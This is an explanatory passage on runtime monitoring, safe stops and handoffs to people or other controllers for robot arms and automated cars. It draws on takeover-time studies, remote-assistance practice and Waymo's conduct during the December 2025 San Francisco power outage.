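The *recoverable set* is the set of states from which the backup can succeed. If the machine starts inside this set and the check always works, it stays inside, however badly the policy behaves. The switch therefore has to happen while the backup can still reach a safe state.

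For the arm, the necessary distance from the hands is

d = v · t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay before braking starts and a the gentle deceleration that keeps the tea in the cup. A monitor that scores the arm every 0.4 seconds can take that long to notice a change, and waiting for three alarms in a row adds another 0.8 seconds.

| Speed | Distance needed, one alarm | Distance needed, three alarms in a row |
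|---|---|---|
| 20 cm/s | 11.3 cm | 27.3 cm |
| 5 cm/s | 2.2 cm | 6.2 cm |

At full speed, the cup would travel 88 centimeters in the 4.4 seconds that the hidden Markov model needed to reach 95% confidence in the route. Slowing down first therefore keeps a spill-free stop possible while the monitor identifies the route.

A car's recoverable set can shrink suddenly. On a highway with a shoulder, the backup can pull over, but in a tunnel without a shoulder, it can only stop in its lane or drive on to the exit. An alarm is therefore much more useful just before the car enters the tunnel, while it can still pull over, than just after.

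Any safety proof for a backup controller also depends on a model of the world. According to Koopman, Exponent identified no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, which pulled over much as its design intended for a side impact. A proof that the car could pull over without hitting any tracked object wouldn't have protected the person under the car, because the tracker had lost them. A backup therefore needs some sensing that doesn't share the main system's blind spots.

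### Matching the response to the mode

The table gives a reasonable response for each kind of mode in the tea example, assuming the arm is bolted down and can hold still safely.

| Mode | Situation | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Right-hand route, nobody there | Continue |
| Strategy | Left-hand route, hands still well ahead | Slow down, then hold short of the hands |
| Strategy | Left-hand route, cup already above the hands | Move the cup clear at the same height |
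| Task | Reaching for the sugar bowl | Hold, then retreat |
| Task | Already holding the sugar bowl | Put it down, then retreat |
| Failure | Missed grasp | Retreat and try again |
| Failure | No progress | Hold and ask for help |
| Failure | Cup slipping | Lower it to the table if the space below is clear |
| Failure | Hand trapped | Back off in the direction that releases the hand |
| Unknown | Nothing touching a person | Slow down and hold |

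The label matters only when the plausible modes require different responses. If the arm might be going left or lifting the cup over the jug, and holding still is safe in both cases, it can hold still without knowing which. Moving usually requires stronger evidence about the mode. The Cruise car could have stayed where it was after either a frontal or a side impact, so it needed a reliable label only to justify pulling over.

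A hazard sensor would probably protect the hands on the table better than detecting the route. A depth camera that measures the distance between the cup and the hands works on any route, including ones nobody listed. It only has to trigger a stop with 11 centimeters to spare, plus a margin for its own errors. Knowing the route would give an earlier warning and might let the robot switch to the right-hand side instead of stopping.

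A simple signal also limited the harm in the Cruise collision. The car stopped when its wheels slipped, although it had not detected the person underneath. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 meters.

Hazard sensors can't detect that a robot is doing the wrong task. An arm that reaches smoothly for the sugar bowl instead of the requested object isn't close to anyone or pressing on anything, so only a monitor that identifies the target can catch the mistake. A false alarm does little harm in this case, since the arm can pause and check.

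A safe stop is harder to choose for failure modes, because a contact sensor can detect that the arm is touching something without showing whether it is a jammed cup or a trapped hand, and the right movement for one could make the other worse. The failure labels from VLA-TuG are too unreliable on new tasks for choosing which way the arm pushes when a hand might be trapped, but a robot could reasonably use them to decide whether to retry a grasp when nobody is within reach.

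The robot can also check for a specific result instead of relying on a general failure label. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) trains skills that predict their own effects along with the movement, which lets the robot monitor its progress and replan. If a grasp should leave the cup in the gripper but a sensor shows the gripper is empty, the robot can back its arm away and try again without identifying why the grasp failed.

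## Handing control to a person or another controller

A safe stop can leave the task unfinished, with the arm's tea undelivered or the car's passenger still on board. A handoff transfers control from the policy to a person or another controller that can finish the task. The receiver can also take over while the machine is still moving, which avoids the stop but requires much more advance warning.

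### The time budget

Once a policy starts to go wrong, the monitor has to raise an alarm, control has to pass to the receiver, the receiver has to understand the situation, and the machine has to make the corrective movement. All this has to fit into the time before the harm:

time available ≥ alarm delay + transfer + orientation + correction

Lead time starts at the alarm, so it has to cover the last three terms.

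When the receiver is a person, orientation usually takes longest. The best measurements come from drivers taking over from an automated car. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these takeovers. It defines *takeover time* as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate input, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds.

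Suppose a person supervising the arm responds as fast as that average driver, which is only a rough assumption. The monitor waits for three alarms in a row, which takes up to 1.2 seconds. Switching to the operator's controls takes another 0.2 seconds, and a gentle stop takes a third of a second. With the person's response time, the total is about 4.5 seconds, during which the cup travels 86 centimeters at full speed, compared with 27 centimeters for the automatic stop.

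At 5 centimeters per second, the same handoff needs 21 centimeters, which is more realistic. Having the arm stop by itself and hold the cup is better still, because the operator can then take a minute to look around. The operator's controls also have to match the arm's position before they take effect, or the arm may jump and spill the tea.

A car on a highway is less able to wait for a person to take over. In the driving simulator used for *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour asks the driver to take over when it is 7 seconds, or 194 meters, from a collision scene. Liang, Calvert and van Lint's review includes another experiment at the same speed, in which drivers had 10 seconds of notice and took between 1.4 and 6.7 seconds to respond, with a median of 3.5. The table combines these figures, assuming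 that the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes. Stopping with hard braking then takes another 48 meters.

| Takeover time | Distance left with 7 s of notice | Distance left with 10 s of notice |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s (average across studies) | 119 m | 202 m |
| 3.5 s (median in the experiment) | 97 m | 181 m |
| 6.7 s (slowest in the experiment) | 8 m | 92 m |

The slowest driver would hit the obstacle at about 91 kilometers per hour with 7 seconds of notice, but would stop 43 meters short of it with 10 seconds. The driving probes in the CARLA simulator gave about 1.4 to 1.7 seconds of warning, which is too short even for the average driver, so a car that relies on such a probe has to start braking by itself.

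### How well drivers take over

Drivers' average takeover times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies. Most drivers respond fairly quickly but a few take far longer, so Liang, Calvert and van Lint warn against designing for the average. In one experiment they list, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) cites earlier research showing that heavier traffic also makes takeovers worse. In 1,143 takeovers reported by four car manufacturers, the average was only 1.14 seconds, possibly because many of the drivers were test drivers who were already watching the road.

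The type of alert modestly affects how quickly people respond. In one experiment, drivers watching a video took 2.42 seconds to respond to a visual alert alone and 1.88 seconds to a visual alert with vibration.

Giving drivers more notice helps only up to a point. In their review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint divide the notice into the expected takeover time and a buffer for completing the maneuver. In the experiments they compared, the recommended notice left an average buffer of 6 seconds after a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. But drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm, and they tend to respond more slowly when they have more time. The review therefore recommends adjusting the notice to the driver and the traffic. A monitor can do this only if it detects the problem early enough to allow different lengths of notice.

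UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally gives the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a takeover request before the car begins its fallback stop, though a hazard may be less than 10 seconds away. After a severe failure, the car may begin the stop immediately. According to the regulation's introduction, in a copy from the automotive information company MarkLines, any built-in screen the driver is using for something other than driving must switch off as soon as the car requests a takeover.

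A driver can respond quickly to a takeover request and still take over badly. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, point out that having hands on the wheel and eyes on the road only weakly predicts a safe takeover. They built a model of the driver's first few seconds in control, with separate settings for errors in judging distance, sensitivity to fast-approaching objects, and delay between deciding and acting. During the takeover, the program updates these settings to fit the driver's steering and braking and predicts what the driver will do next.

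In a test with 41 people, the updated model predicted more of the hazardous takeovers than versions with fixed settings, and predicted them earlier. This extends mode detection to the person taking control. A car could use such a model to keep checking that person after the handoff and help if the takeover is going badly.

### Alerts that give a reason

An alert can also tell the driver what is wrong. In a driving-simulator study published in 2015, Jeamin Koo and colleagues compared messages given just before a car braked automatically. Messages that gave the reason, such as "Obstacle ahead", led to better driving than messages that described the action, such as "The car is braking". Giving both led to the safest driving but annoyed the drivers. These results are encouraging but fairly old, and the study didn't test alerts that ask the driver to take over.

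Telling drivers why they must take over may improve what they do more than how soon they do it. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) found that drivers with better awareness of the situation looked up and pressed the takeover switch sooner, but awareness added little to explaining when they made their first deliberate input. A spoken reason also takes time to hear, and a car at 100 kilometers per hour travels 28 meters each second, so the tone or vibration should come first.

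### Remote assistance

A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to take over, so companies keep staff on call elsewhere. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, covers seven companies in the United States and reports that these staff generally give guidance or approval while the car's software continues to drive. Tesla is an exception because its staff can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour. *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (The Star, 2026) reports that Waymo's assistants only advise, and that just one US-based team, which handles crashes and other incidents, could move a stopped vehicle.

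An assistant who only gives advice avoids the hardest part of a handoff, which is taking over the steering of a moving car. The advice still has to arrive while it is relevant. Waymo (2026) gives the typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff abroad. Another company, May Mobility, gave Markey's office a worst-case figure of 500 milliseconds. These delays matter little if the car is waiting safely at an intersection, but they would matter a lot if it needed an answer to avoid a crash.

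The advice can also be wrong. All seven companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous guidance. But federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The software therefore needs to check the person's answer against what its own sensors detect, especially when the answer allows the car to move.

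None of the seven companies would disclose how often their cars ask for help, which largely determines how many people they need on duty. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any given time for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026).

### The San Francisco power failure

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. A few days later, Waymo said in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in requests had created a backlog, with slow responses adding to the congestion.

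In a fuller account filed with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) said that the first traffic signals went dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests from the cars began to far exceed their usual level, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is probably the number of stops rather than the number of cars.

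SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one that caused the outage. A stop can therefore do harm even if the car later drives on, so the 96% figure is a poor measure of safety.

Stopping and asking for help is sensible for one car at one dark signal, but the trouble came from hundreds of cars following the same rule and depending on the same staff. According to Fortune (2025), Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure" and saw no sign of a software failure in the cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks. More staff can't help a car that has lost its connection. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were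 blocking others. Staff may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately.

### When many machines ask at once

A simple model shows how suddenly a help desk can become overloaded. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 400 cars share 20 assistants and each request takes 30 seconds, so the assistants can answer 40 a minute. Each car drives until it asks for help at a random moment, then stands still until it gets an answer.

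| Situation | Average driving time between requests | Assistants | Cars standing still, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 60 minutes | 20 | 3 |
| Power failure | 5 minutes | 20 | 200 |
| Power failure, twice the staff | 5 minutes | 40 | 39 |
| Power failure, half as many requests | 10 minutes | 20 | 25 |

In the second row, the cars would make about 73 requests a minute if they never had to queue, but the assistants can answer only 40. The queue grows until half the fleet is stopped, which reduces new requests to 40 a minute. Each car then waits an average of 4.5 minutes for help that takes 30 seconds. The model leaves out the traffic jams that stopped cars cause, so the real situation could be worse.

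Halving the requests works slightly better here than doubling the staff, and Waymo's fixes partly take that approach. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives its cars more context and reduces their requests about dark signals. A sudden rise in such requests also triggers an internal alert. Similarly, if all the robot arms in a group of 50 start sending help requests within a few minutes, there is probably a shared cause, such as a change in the lighting, and pausing them all with one decision may be better than making 50 separate handoffs.

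One operator can't supervise many arms if alarms are frequent, even when the alarms have no shared cause. The monitor in the earlier example raised about 67 alarms per robot in an eight-hour shift, most of them false. If each alarm took one minute to handle, seven robots would keep one person busy for almost the entire shift.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot can limit this workload by being selective about when it asks for help. ThriftyDAgger, published by Ryan Hoque and colleagues in 2021, requests a person when the situation is too unfamiliar or when a learned estimate of the chance of success falls too low. The developer chooses how much of the time a person should be in control, and the program sets both thresholds to match.

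Hoque and colleagues had ten people each supervise three robots while also doing a task that required concentration. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots performed 80% better and the people 58% better than with the next best method, and the supervisor had less work. ThriftyDAgger doesn't identify a behavior mode, so this gain came from better timing of the handovers alone.

With KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, the robot asks a person a more specific question. A language model suggests several next actions, and a conformal threshold removes the unlikely ones. If more than one remains, the robot asks the person to choose. For example, if it is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls on the counter, it can ask which one. The options are candidate task modes, so the answer selects a mode before the arm moves. This resolves an unclear instruction, but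 it wouldn't detect an arm that heads for the sugar bowl after the person has clearly asked for the cup.

A person who must act before a failure may have too little time. In Podolinsky and colleagues' rollouts on a real robot, failures became apparent after an average of 2.0 seconds for the wrong object, 4.7 for a missed grasp and 8.3 for a bad placement. A supervisor who responded as fast as the average driver would be too late for a typical wrong-object failure even if the alarm came on the first step. The simulated tasks in LIBERO-X left more time, with averages of 5.8, 12.0 and 21.9 seconds. The real robot would usually have to pause at the alarm before asking for help.

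### Handing over to another policy

Another controller can receive the current camera images and joint positions immediately, so it can assess the situation in about the time of one policy call, whereas a person needs seconds to look up from a video. It matters more whether the controller can succeed from the state in which it receives the robot. A policy that has only grasped upright cups may fail if it takes over after the cup has tipped.

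In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026) coordinates several policies by estimating and maximizing the chance that a whole sequence succeeds. Suppose an immediate second attempt at grasping the cup has a 60% chance of success. Retreating first works 95% of the time and, when it works, raises the chance of a good grasp to 80%. Retreating and then grasping therefore succeeds 76% of the time, so it is the better choice. These probabilities depend on the state, and a monitor that identifies the failure mode could improve the estimates.

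VLA-TuG uses a simpler kind of transfer. When the failure score crosses its threshold, the program pauses the VLA, another controller moves the arm slightly, and the VLA resumes. In a simulated task, the robot was supposed to put a bowl in the left compartment of a dish drainer but was about to use the right one. After a nudge to the left, it succeeded. In a task with a real robot, the gripper was about to miss a mushroom and hit the table. After the controller moved the wrist camera toward the mushroom, the robot grasped it.

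These demonstrations show how an early alarm could lead to a correction, but they don't measure how often that works. Podolinsky and colleagues call the corrections heuristic and say they did not evaluate them. Even a higher success rate with the corrections wouldn't show which part had helped, because the VLA draws new noise when it resumes and might sometimes succeed after a pause with no nudge. A fair test would start from the same states and compare no intervention, a pause alone, a random nudge, and a nudge chosen for the failure mode.

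RoboMonitor's recoveries on a real robot are stronger evidence that handing over control can work, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from identifying the task phase and how much came from a timely alarm.

### Does naming the mode improve the handoff?

None of the robot experiments described above shows that naming the mode leads to a better handoff than an alarm alone. VLA-TuG names the failure mode, but its corrections were only demonstrations. Podolinsky and colleagues also list two methods, RL²-VLA and LFP, that correct a VLA after a calibrated alarm without predicting the failure mode. Koo and colleagues' driving study suggests that a reason can help a person, but "Obstacle ahead" describes the road, while a mode label describes what the policy is doing. A driver can also check for an obstacle by looking up, but a label such as "wrong target" is harder to check before the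 arm has moved far.

Naming the mode could plausibly still help. An operator who sees "reaching for the sugar bowl" knows where to look and what to correct, which they would have to work out after hearing only a buzzer. But a wrong label could slow them down. Suppose a correct label saves the operator 2 seconds and a wrong one loses 3. The label then saves time on average only if it is right more than 60% of the time. VLA-TuG was right 54% of the time on familiar real-robot tasks and 22% on new ones, so under these made-up numbers the operator would be better off with the buzzer.

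Showing operators the three most likely modes instead of one would include the right mode more often, but would give them more to read. An experiment could compare the options by giving operators the same alarms with no label, a correct label, the monitor's actual label or its top three, and measuring how often they prevent the failure. Testing the actual labels matters most, because a test with only correct labels would measure the benefit of a monitor that is always right, which nobody has built yet.
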